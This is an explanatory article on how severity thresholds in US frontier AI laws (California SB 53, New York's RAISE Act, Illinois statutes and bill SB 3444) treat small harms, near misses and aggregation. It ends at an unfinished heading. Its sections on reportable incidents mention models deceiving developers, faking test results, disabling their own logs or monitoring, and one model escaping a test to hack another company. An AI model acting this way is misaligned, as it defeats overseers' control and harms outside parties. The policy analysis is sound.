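# How severity thresholds in AI risk frameworks handle many small harms and near misses

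## Severity thresholds, small harms and near misses: the basic ideas

A severity threshold is a fixed amount or kind of harm at which a legal duty, a company commitment or a liability rule starts to apply. Law and safety engineering have long used such thresholds, and they now appear throughout the rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some thresholds are numerical. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier developers, defines "catastrophic risk" partly by the size of a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Other thresholds are based on the kind of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares such definitions, notes that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats the death of one person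 as a "serious incident".

The word "threshold" is used for rules with quite different purposes. In a reporting rule, the threshold determines whether a company must tell a regulator about an event. The harm has usually already happened, and the report gives the regulator information.

A threshold for precautions applies earlier and depends on a forecast. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the usual procedure in other industries. A company estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, compares the estimate with a preset limit, and adds safety measures until the estimate falls below the limit. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers have mostly preferred capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards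 when a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as at helping to make a biological weapon. Ability is easier to test than risk, but these thresholds account for severity only indirectly, through the choice of which abilities to worry about.

A threshold can also change liability, meaning who pays or is punished, and how much. In criminal law, for example, an assault becomes an aggravated assault once it causes serious bodily harm. Kolber (2021) uses this example in *Line Drawing in the Dark* to show how much can depend on a word like "serious".

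The same number may suit one of these uses and not another. Fifty foreseeable deaths might be a defensible threshold for halting a product launch, but fifty actual deaths is very late for a regulator to first hear about a failure.

### What falls below the line

A sub-threshold incident causes real harm, but less than the rule requires. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Such incidents are conceptually simple, because drafters who want a rule to cover them can lower the number or add a measure that fits.

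Lowering the threshold does not help much with diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people or many uses that no single event is severe. A rule needs some way to add these small harms together. Sometimes there are separate events to add, but sometimes there is only a standing condition, a continuing harm across a population with no clear start, end or single event to report. Gomez and colleagues put emotional dependence on chatbots and the slow erosion of reliable information in this class. They point out that if the mere presence of such harm triggers a duty, the duty is always triggered and the trigger soon becomes meaningless, but if it does not, nobody ever has to report the harm.

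A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Because the actual harm is zero, even a very low threshold for actual harm excludes it. Many real cases involve some actual harm but could have caused more. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which are credentials that let software act on an account. Gomez and colleagues scored the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale and the harm an attacker could have caused at 4 to 5. They treated the case as a strong near miss, though a little harm had occurred.

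Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy definitions require realised harm, and AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses like those in mature high-risk industries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing.

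Gomez and colleagues made an early attempt to test how much these gaps matter in practice. They developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, individually severe events in which the AI's causal role was identifiable. Cumulative harm and near misses were harder, and the criteria handled them only because the designers had included separate steps for grouping related incidents and for assessing closely averted ones. The severity scale also had a weakness. Two cases of psychological and sexual harm scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine categories. A framework can therefore miss serious harm that is spread across several categories, as well as harm that is spread across many events. The study shows that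 this can happen, but ten cases judged by one team are weak evidence of how often it does.

### The cliff

A cliff is a sudden change in consequences when harm crosses a threshold by a small amount. Write h for the harm from one incident, T for the threshold and C(h) for the legal consequence, which might be a duty to report, a fine or the loss of a defence. Then:

C(h) = 0 if h < T

C(h) = K if h ≥ T

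K is a fixed amount. Nothing happens as h rises towards T, then everything happens at once, then again nothing.

Suppose a rule applies only to a single incident with more than 50 deaths, so T is 51. If twenty separate incidents kill 49 people each, 980 people die and the rule imposes no consequence. A single incident with 51 deaths brings the full consequence, K. Other laws would no doubt apply to the 980 deaths, and a rule about *foreseeable* harm might too, since an incident with 51 deaths is plausible after several with 49. But a rule based only on the realised harm of each incident would not apply to any of the twenty.

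The result depends on the word "separate" as much as on the number 50. If a regulator treats the twenty incidents as one because they share a cause, their total is at least 19 times the threshold. An aggregation rule says when to add events together in this way. Banking and chemical safety have worked examples, but the matter is unsettled for AI. The AI Incident Database classes an incident as a "variant" if it shares the causes, type of harm and AI systems of one already on file, but this is a cataloguing rule with no legal effect. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many and how to count harm that a single model spreads over many people or deployments.

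Some legal consequences can instead change gradually. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, compares this to a dimmer switch, where a small turn of the knob changes the light slightly. He calls such rules smooth and rules with cliffs bumpy. Tort law once had a very steep cliff in the doctrine of contributory negligence, under which an injured person who was even slightly at fault could recover nothing. Most American jurisdictions have since moved to comparative negligence, which reduces the award in proportion to fault. One attraction of a smooth rule is that if the legislature sets it slightly wrong, outcomes are only slightly wrong, whereas a slightly misplaced cliff gives some people entirely the wrong outcome.

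Safety regulators have their own way of making a severity cutoff less abrupt. Koessler and colleagues describe the F/N diagram, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The regulator draws a sloping line across it, so that the deadlier the accident, the rarer it must be. The line also limits how often small accidents may happen. In the example that Koessler and colleagues reproduce, twenty accidents a year with 49 deaths each would lie deep in the intolerable region.

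### Why draw a line at all

The case for a fixed line begins with legal certainty. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, argues that a precise rule usually takes more work to write, while a vague standard takes more work to interpret each time someone has to decide how to act. An on-call engineer can apply "more than 50 people" once the casualties are known, though that may take time, but would need a lawyer to interpret "significant harm". Even Kolber, who criticizes sharp cutoffs, accepts some of them for this reason. American police may generally make an arrest in public without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe that the suspect committed a felony. Whether a crime is a felony is only a crude guide to its seriousness, but officers find the category easy to use.

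Companies have strong reasons to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes this harder and makes it more likely that someone acts on the estimate.

Every report also takes time to write and time for the regulator to read, however small the event. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports. An agency that receives a report of every event may not read any of them properly. This is a good argument for some filter, but a weaker one for filtering by severity alone, and the California report also recommends criteria broad enough to cover unforeseen sources of risk.

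The remaining argument concerns how total harm is divided between large and small events. If a few disasters account for most of the damage, a rule that ignores everything else misses little of it. Whether they do depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A standard mathematical illustration, which uses no AI data, shows how sensitive the answer is to that rate.

Let every event cause harm of at least 1, and let the probability that an event causes harm above x be x^(−a). This is a power law, and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail, that is, more very large events. The density of events of size x is then a·x^(−a−1). Multiplying by x and integrating from T upwards gives the harm per event that comes from events above T:

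a/(a − 1) × T^(1−a)

This holds if a is greater than 1. Setting T = 1 gives the average harm from all events, a/(a − 1), and dividing the one by the other leaves the share of total harm that comes from events above the threshold:

share above T = T^(1−a)

For a threshold of 50 the results are as follows.

| Exponent a | Share of events above 50 | Share of total harm from those events |
|---|---|---|
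| 2 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 1.4% | 68% |

At a = 1.1, a regulator who studies only the events above the threshold of 50 looks at one event in 74 and covers two thirds of the harm. At a = 2, the same threshold leaves out 98% of the harm because the tail is thinner.

Data on wars and natural disasters support using the line. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports exponents of about 1.5 for earthquakes, 1.65 for storms, 1.5 to 1.6 for wars and 1.8 for miscellaneous accidents. These appear to be density exponents, so a is one lower, between about 0.5 and 0.8. When a is below 1, the formula above no longer applies, because the theoretical average is infinite and the largest events dominate the total. A finite answer requires a cap on the size of the worst event. With a = 0.6 and a cap of one million deaths, events with more than 50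 deaths account for about 98% of all deaths. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* cites older work on wars that found a density exponent of about 2, which puts a near the borderline value of 1.

Whether AI harm resembles earthquakes in this respect is unknown. Koessler and colleagues note that past AI incidents provide little data, and nobody can fit the tail of a distribution from a handful of points. More data would not solve a second problem, which is that the calculation assumes a list of distinct events, each with a size, and so leaves out standing conditions. At most, then, a heavy tail justifies neglecting moderate incidents. It does not justify neglecting near misses, which if anything matter more when rare disasters account for most of the total harm, because they can warn of a disaster while doing little harm themselves.

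### What people do near a cliff

The discussion so far has treated the harm as fixed, but a cliff gives people reasons to behave in ways that the rule's drafters did not want. The best-documented examples come from taxation, where economists call a cliff a "notch".

One response to a threshold is to split something large into parts that each fall below it. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes Jerusalem's property tax in 2010, which charged a higher rate per square metre on the whole of any flat larger than 120 square metres. In one zone, crossing that limit added 1,682 shekels to the annual tax. The paper also repeats an anecdotal report that some people bought two adjacent flats below the limit and knocked down the wall between them. Under a rule that applies the threshold to each incident, a company could similarly report one failure as several, divided by customer, date or model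 version. Splitting can also happen across firms. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2019) notes that firms too small to be regulated may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them.

Companies can also respond to a threshold by classifying incidents below it. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon appeared on the market. With AI incidents, a company could dispute whether the harm was "serious", or whether the AI or its user caused it. Where the threshold applies to a forecast, the company can produce a low forecast. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main objections to risk thresholds, since AI risk estimates are uncertain enough for a company to reach the figure it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest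 that regulators check the estimates, or require outside assessors who each judge only one step in a chain of events.

A company may also avoid finding out how much harm its product does. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse a model in which firms can investigate the dangers of their own products. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers if firms' knowledge is held fixed, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. A reporting threshold creates a similar temptation, since an incident that nobody has measured has not visibly crossed the threshold. The model is theoretical and isn't based on observations of AI companies. Its result is in tension with the argument of Gomez and colleagues, who support mandatory reporting because developers hold most of the early evidence of AI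 hazards and have the least incentive to report it. Both points can be right, and together they suggest that a duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

Finally, a cliff gives no reason to take extra care once harm has passed the threshold. If the 51st death brings consequence K, the 52nd brings nothing more, and an incident with 6,000 deaths brings the same consequence as one with 60. The incentive is equally weak well below the threshold. The US Gas Guzzler Tax has a similar pattern. It rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls, so a manufacturer whose car just misses a lower tax step saves about $800 a car on average by gaining a tenth of a mile per gallon, while one whose car is in the middle of a step has little reason to improve it. Slemrod reports a calculation that the fuel savings these steps induced were worth less than they cost the manufacturers.

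The analogy with taxes is limited because nobody chooses to have an accident with exactly 49 deaths the way a builder chooses the floor area of a flat. Companies are therefore less likely to manipulate the harm itself than to manipulate records, categories and forecasts. The incentive to manipulate should also depend on K, since many more companies would go to great trouble to avoid a ruinous judgment than to avoid filling in a form. A company well past a threshold also still has reasons to limit further harm, including lawsuits under ordinary law, its reputation and the consciences of its staff.

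### How researchers detect these effects

Bunching is an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* finds many firms with exactly 49 employees in France, where extra duties begin at 50. Without the rule, the number of firms would probably decline smoothly with size, so a spike at 49 is evidence that employers, or their record-keepers, are responding to the rule. Researchers measure the response by drawing the smooth curve that would probably have existed without the threshold and counting the excess cases above that curve. There should also be a gap just past the threshold, where the excess cases would otherwise have been.

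The size of the spike gives some indication of how burdensome the rule is. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) explains that a rule that costs nothing produces no bunching, while a costly one pushes a significant number of firms below the threshold. The French spike corresponds to a one-off cost of about a year of an average employee's salary, plus a very small payroll tax. The method also works for thresholds of harm. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* finds that firms cluster near the emissions level at which California's carbon market begins to regulate them.

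However, a spike alone doesn't show how people got below the line. A firm may have cut its emissions or only the emissions it reported. Knowing who bunches can offer a clue. Slemrod notes that bunching around an income limit for an American savings credit was strongest among taxpayers with business income, who have more discretion over the figure they declare. The absence of a spike also doesn't prove that people are indifferent to the line. In Pakistan, many wage earners stayed at incomes just above a tax notch even though earning slightly less would have left them better off, apparently because they could not easily adjust their pay.

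Bunching shows whether people respond to a threshold in advance. Researchers use regression discontinuity to measure the effect of crossing it, by comparing cases just above the threshold with cases just below. If a regulator investigates every accident with losses of at least $100,000, companies with losses of $101,000 and $99,000 probably differ very little, except that the first group was investigated. If that group has clearly fewer accidents over the next few years, the investigation is the likely reason. Comparing all investigated companies with all the others would not isolate the effect of investigation, because companies with large accidents differ from the rest in many ways.

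The method assumes that companies near the line fall on one side or the other by chance. If companies with good lawyers can get a $101,000 loss reported as $99,000, the two groups are no longer alike, and the comparison mixes the effect of having good lawyers with the effect of an investigation. Researchers therefore check for bunching before they trust a regression discontinuity. Even a sound result applies only near the line. The imaginary study would show what an investigation does after a loss of about $100,000, but very little about its effect after a loss of $1,000 or $1 billion.

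## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws specifically for developers of frontier AI. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and an Illinois law of July 2026 have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's state legislation bulletin *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three laws share the single-incident threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

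Companies must report some incidents that fall below the severity threshold. The threshold mainly determines which risks a company must plan for, and the laws define reportable incidents separately. A single injury is sometimes enough to require a report, and one kind of event must be reported even if no one is injured.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the state attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation, only from the large ones.

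Reporting is voluntary for models below the computing threshold, however much harm they do. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out a growing danger. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, run on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

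### How SB 53 defines catastrophic risk

In the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
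2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only listed behaviours, and giving bad medical advice is not one of them. A model that gave such advice to millions of people might therefore contribute to thousands of deaths without posing a catastrophic risk under the definition. Lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to one would not change this. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, unless the source is another foundation model.

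The act treats casualties and property damage as alternative thresholds and has no way to combine them. An attack that seriously injured exactly 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would fall just short of both. Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in their own severity scale. The act does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether severe psychological harm counts. It defines property to include intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

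A large developer must publicly explain how it identifies models that could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about them, even if nobody has died. But the act sets no maximum probability for such a risk, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures. The figure of 50 helps determine which risks a framework must address, while each company chooses its own thresholds and so decides how strict the framework is. The state can penalize a company for departing from the thresholds it chose.

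SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also limits its whistleblower protections and its restrictions on local rules. The act protects certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public, but the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reported a long series of small injuries could not rely on that protection, although the act also protects those who disclose violations of its own rules, and California's general whistleblower law still applies. The act also stops cities and counties from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but apparently not from making rules about smaller harms.

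### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The amount of harm required for each varies a good deal.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights | Any death or bodily injury |
| Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | Some harm, but the amount is open to dispute |
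| Loss of control of a frontier model | Any death or bodily injury |
| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. One bodily injury is a low bar for reporting a theft of weights, but an odd one, because the theft itself injures nobody. If a criminal group copies a model's weights in March and uses them in October to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in October. A report is of little use as a warning by then, and the developer may never learn that the stolen model was involved. If the group is instead caught in September, the theft is a near miss and the developer need not report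 it under this heading, even if the weights were worth billions.

The act's whistleblower chapter has a second, wider definition of critical safety incident, which also covers property loss from a theft of model weights. The wider definition has little practical effect, because the chapter uses it to identify which employees are protected (those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents), while the duty to report depends on the narrower one.

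Loss of control has the same threshold of one death or bodily injury, and the act doesn't define "loss of control". A model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers may do a lot of damage without injuring anyone. When this happened in 2026, the state's position was that the event did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

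Deception is the only event on the list that a developer must report even when no harm has occurred. The act therefore covers some near misses, but only under narrow conditions. The model must deceive its developer, not just a user or an outside evaluator. It must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and a model that openly ignored an instruction would not qualify. The act also excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion would seem not to apply if a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during an ordinary programming test.

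The last condition is the hardest to apply. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the definition of catastrophic risk includes the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model that fakes a test result to hide a fault in a shopping website has deceived its developer, but the connection with mass casualties is remote. A model that disables the logs recording its own actions is a stronger case. In cases between these, the developer's employees have to decide how much one episode reveals about a danger that has not yet appeared, and the act gives no baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

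### Whether a materialized risk needs more than 50 casualties

The second kind of incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This phrase has at least two plausible readings, and whether the law covers many serious events depends on which reading applies.

On the strict reading, a risk that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injury materializes only when that many people actually do. On the wide reading, it materializes when the dangerous event occurs, even if the harm is smaller than it might have been. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who makes a nerve agent and releases it in a crowded station, but the ventilation carries most of it away and four people die. The developer must report the incident on the wide reading. On the strict reading it need not, because none of the other categories fits either: nobody stole the weights, the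 developer did not lose control of the model, and the model did not deceive the developer. The police would know about the attack, but they might not know that the attacker had help from an AI model.

The strict reading fits the words better. The definition of catastrophic risk describes a particular outcome, and four deaths do not meet it. The drafters said so explicitly where they wanted any injury to be enough, as with loss of control. The wide reading is supported by the legislature's finding that prompt reports are essential for telling public authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks", and by its direction that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

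A cautious company would probably report the four deaths anyway. The report is short and exempt from public-records requests, and wrongly deciding not to report could cost a large developer up to $1 million. But the office that receives reports may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, so a company's lawyers might still advise it to follow the strict reading.

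### What counts as a single incident

SB 53 doesn't define "incident" and has no rule for adding harms together. Suppose that 30 criminal groups find the same flaw in a model's safeguards and use the model to run autonomous extortion campaigns, each causing $50 million in losses. The total of $1.5 billion is above the threshold if the flaw counts as the incident, but if each campaign is a separate incident, none reaches a tenth of the threshold.

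The harm must arise from a single incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which suggests that the unit is an episode of the model's conduct and not the underlying defect. By that test, a worm released once is probably a single incident even if it damages thousands of companies over several weeks, while the 30 extortion campaigns are probably separate incidents. Other cases are much less clear. If an update caused ten thousand running copies of one model to make the same harmful decision on the same afternoon, one could reasonably count that as one incident or ten thousand.

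The definition covers foreseeable risk, so separate small incidents can still matter. After several of the extortion campaigns, a large developer would have trouble arguing that a single campaign causing more than $1 billion in losses was unforeseeable. Its framework should therefore address that possibility. But this is a much weaker consequence than a report to the state, and it depends on the company drawing the right conclusion from its own records.

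SB 1047, a stricter bill that the California Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, dealt with repeated harm more directly than SB 53. One part of its definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and expressly included a series of attacks as well as a single one. An earlier draft had referred to a single incident or multiple related incidents. Twenty connected attacks on power companies, each causing $30 million in damage, would total $600 million and could have met the final definition. Under SB 53, if the attacks count as separate incidents, each has to be compared with the $1 billion threshold on its own.

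SB 1047 would have solved only part of the problem, because its series wording applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a court would have had to decide how closely attacks must be connected to form a series. The bill does show that drafters of frontier AI laws can add harms together, and that the legislature had such language available a year before it enacted the single-incident rule.

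*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto of SB 1047 to concerns that the bill was too broad and not appropriately based on risk. State bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes.

### Deadlines, and reports that need no incident

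California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule in SB 53 concerns harm that may be about to happen, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover near misses in general. If thieves take a model's weights and openly threaten to use them in an attack, the theft doesn't count under the heading for stolen weights until someone is hurt, even though the danger may be imminent. Until then, the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply unless the event fits one of the other headings. Most companies would surely call the police, but this part of SB 53 doesn't require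 it.

The 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so it matters how hard the developer looks. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a duty to disclose what one knows can weaken the incentive to find out. SB 53 partly compensates by requiring large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow that description. But each developer writes its own description, and a modest monitoring plan is easy to comply with.

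Large developers must also report to the Office of Emergency Services when no incident has occurred. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Internal use includes having a model write code or run experiments inside the company before the public can use it. The framework must explain how the company assesses this risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that all three states require this kind of reporting.

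These summaries are perhaps the most promising way for near misses to reach a regulator. If a model tried to disable its monitoring in February and an engineer stopped it, a good assessment in March would discuss the episode even if nobody judged it a critical safety incident. But the act doesn't require the company to list such episodes, and a summary may cover ten of them in one reassuring sentence. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, so many small harms belong in them only if they bear on the chance of a very large one.

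### How the numbers changed

In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as covering risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By September, the committee put the number of deaths at more than 50. Other amendments in the same period weakened the bill. The committee recorded that the bill's supporters had responded to objections by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers.

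New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, applied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed to change it, and amendments in 2026 replaced its definitions with California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Text | Casualties | Property damage |
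|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | More than 100 | $1 billion |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois law of 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

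If the size of AI incidents followed the power law in the previous section, halving the threshold from 100 casualties to 50 would multiply the number of events above it by 2^a, which is about 1.5 when a is 0.6, 2 when a is 1 and 4 when a is 2. Events with more than 50 casualties would still be rare, and an incident with 45 would still fall below the threshold. Because the property threshold is $1 billion, the amendment also raised the amount of damage that the law implicitly equates with one casualty from $10 million to $20 million.

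The lower number did not necessarily broaden New York's law, because California's definitions also limit the harm to a single incident and to the listed behaviours.

Because of these changes, many published figures are wrong. Many summaries of the RAISE Act still give the old figure of 100. The California committee's summaries mention only deaths, although the enacted definition also counts serious injuries. Capitol News Illinois gave the property threshold in the Illinois law as $1 million instead of $1 billion. It also wrote that developers must report incidents that "could cause harm". A reader would conclude that the law covers ordinary near misses, but it does not, except in some cases of deception.

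### The Illinois law

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. The act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same ambiguities about "single incident" and "materialization". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect at the start of 2027, and the duty to publish a framework begins a year later. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would attach liability rules to a threshold of 100 casualties.

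Illinois sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting an incident. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York has the same 72-hour window. Because the clock starts at reasonable belief, a company has less room to delay by continuing to investigate. This doesn't change the threshold, however, because the belief must still be that one of the four listed events has happened.

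Illinois also requires the independent audits that California dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audits could deter companies from classifying incidents too leniently, but the auditor examines compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in the next section. Since a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, the auditor can test that process. The act doesn't clearly require the auditor to review the company's unreported incidents and decide whether it should have reported them.

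Illinois raises the maximum penalty from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one, but it has no rule for counting repeated harm.

### What the states do with the reports

A developer's report can be very brief. California's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the event involved internal use. The act does not require the model's version, the suspected cause or any earlier events of the same kind. An official would need these details to notice that several reports have a common cause. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes all three laws for requiring developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep.

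Few outsiders will be able to look for patterns in incident reports. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The corresponding Illinois report is due by 1 January 2029. A very low first total from California would be hard to interpret, because it could result from few incidents, a high threshold or poor detection.

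*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, is the most detailed work on putting SB 53 into practice. It presents the act as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, so that governments need not choose between regulating too early and waiting too long. It lists the triage of incident information, meaning the order in which officials examine items and how much attention each gets, among the early decisions that will affect how California manages risk for years. It also urges the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

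SB 53 mostly leaves open how the Office of Emergency Services should triage reports. The office must review every report from a frontier developer, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. Developers only have to report incidents that meet the statutory thresholds, so they may send few reports. Triage will matter more for public reports, which could be numerous and vary widely in quality. If officials rank public reports by the harm already done, they will add a second severity threshold to the statutory one. Ranking them partly by recurrence, or by how bad the outcome could have been, would let the office notice some of the small harms and near misses that developers don't have to report.

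*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to avoid prescribing particular safety measures, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the incident thresholds. A regulator who is unsure which dangers will matter has more reason to collect information about moderate harms and near misses.

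The thresholds themselves may not get much official scrutiny. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but its mandate does not include the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. In Illinois, the agency can recommend changes to any part of the act in its annual report. Governments are already considering larger changes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes expanded incident reporting, among many other changes. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would turn the three states' approach into federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in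 AI Regulation*.

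## Liability that changes at a threshold: an Illinois AI bill and Three Mile Island

Most severity thresholds add a burden for a company whose product causes harm above them. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would have removed a burden instead. Developers of frontier models would often have owed nothing to victims of harm above a certain size, while victims of smaller accidents could still have sued. American nuclear law also changes liability rules at a threshold, but in the victims' favour, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island tested that threshold.

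### The shield in SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm. In addition, either someone must have created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model must have acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) describes developing such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but the bill also requires casualties or damage that meet the threshold.

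Illinois's SB 3444 covers any crime of intent, recklessness or negligence, while the corresponding part of California's SB 53 lists only four crimes. Broader coverage would give developers more risks to plan for under SB 53, but under the Illinois bill it exempts them from paying for more accidents.

To qualify for the shield, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, which describes its tests, risk thresholds and precautions, and a transparency report that summarizes the test results, though it may redact both. The developer must have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol has to explain how the developer will monitor for critical harm after release, but a developer that neglected to do so would keep the shield unless it was reckless. A developer would not need to publish anything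 new for a model that it reasonably expected not to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

The bill protects only developers. Victims could still sue the person who released the nerve agent, though that person is unlikely to have much money.

### 99 casualties and 100

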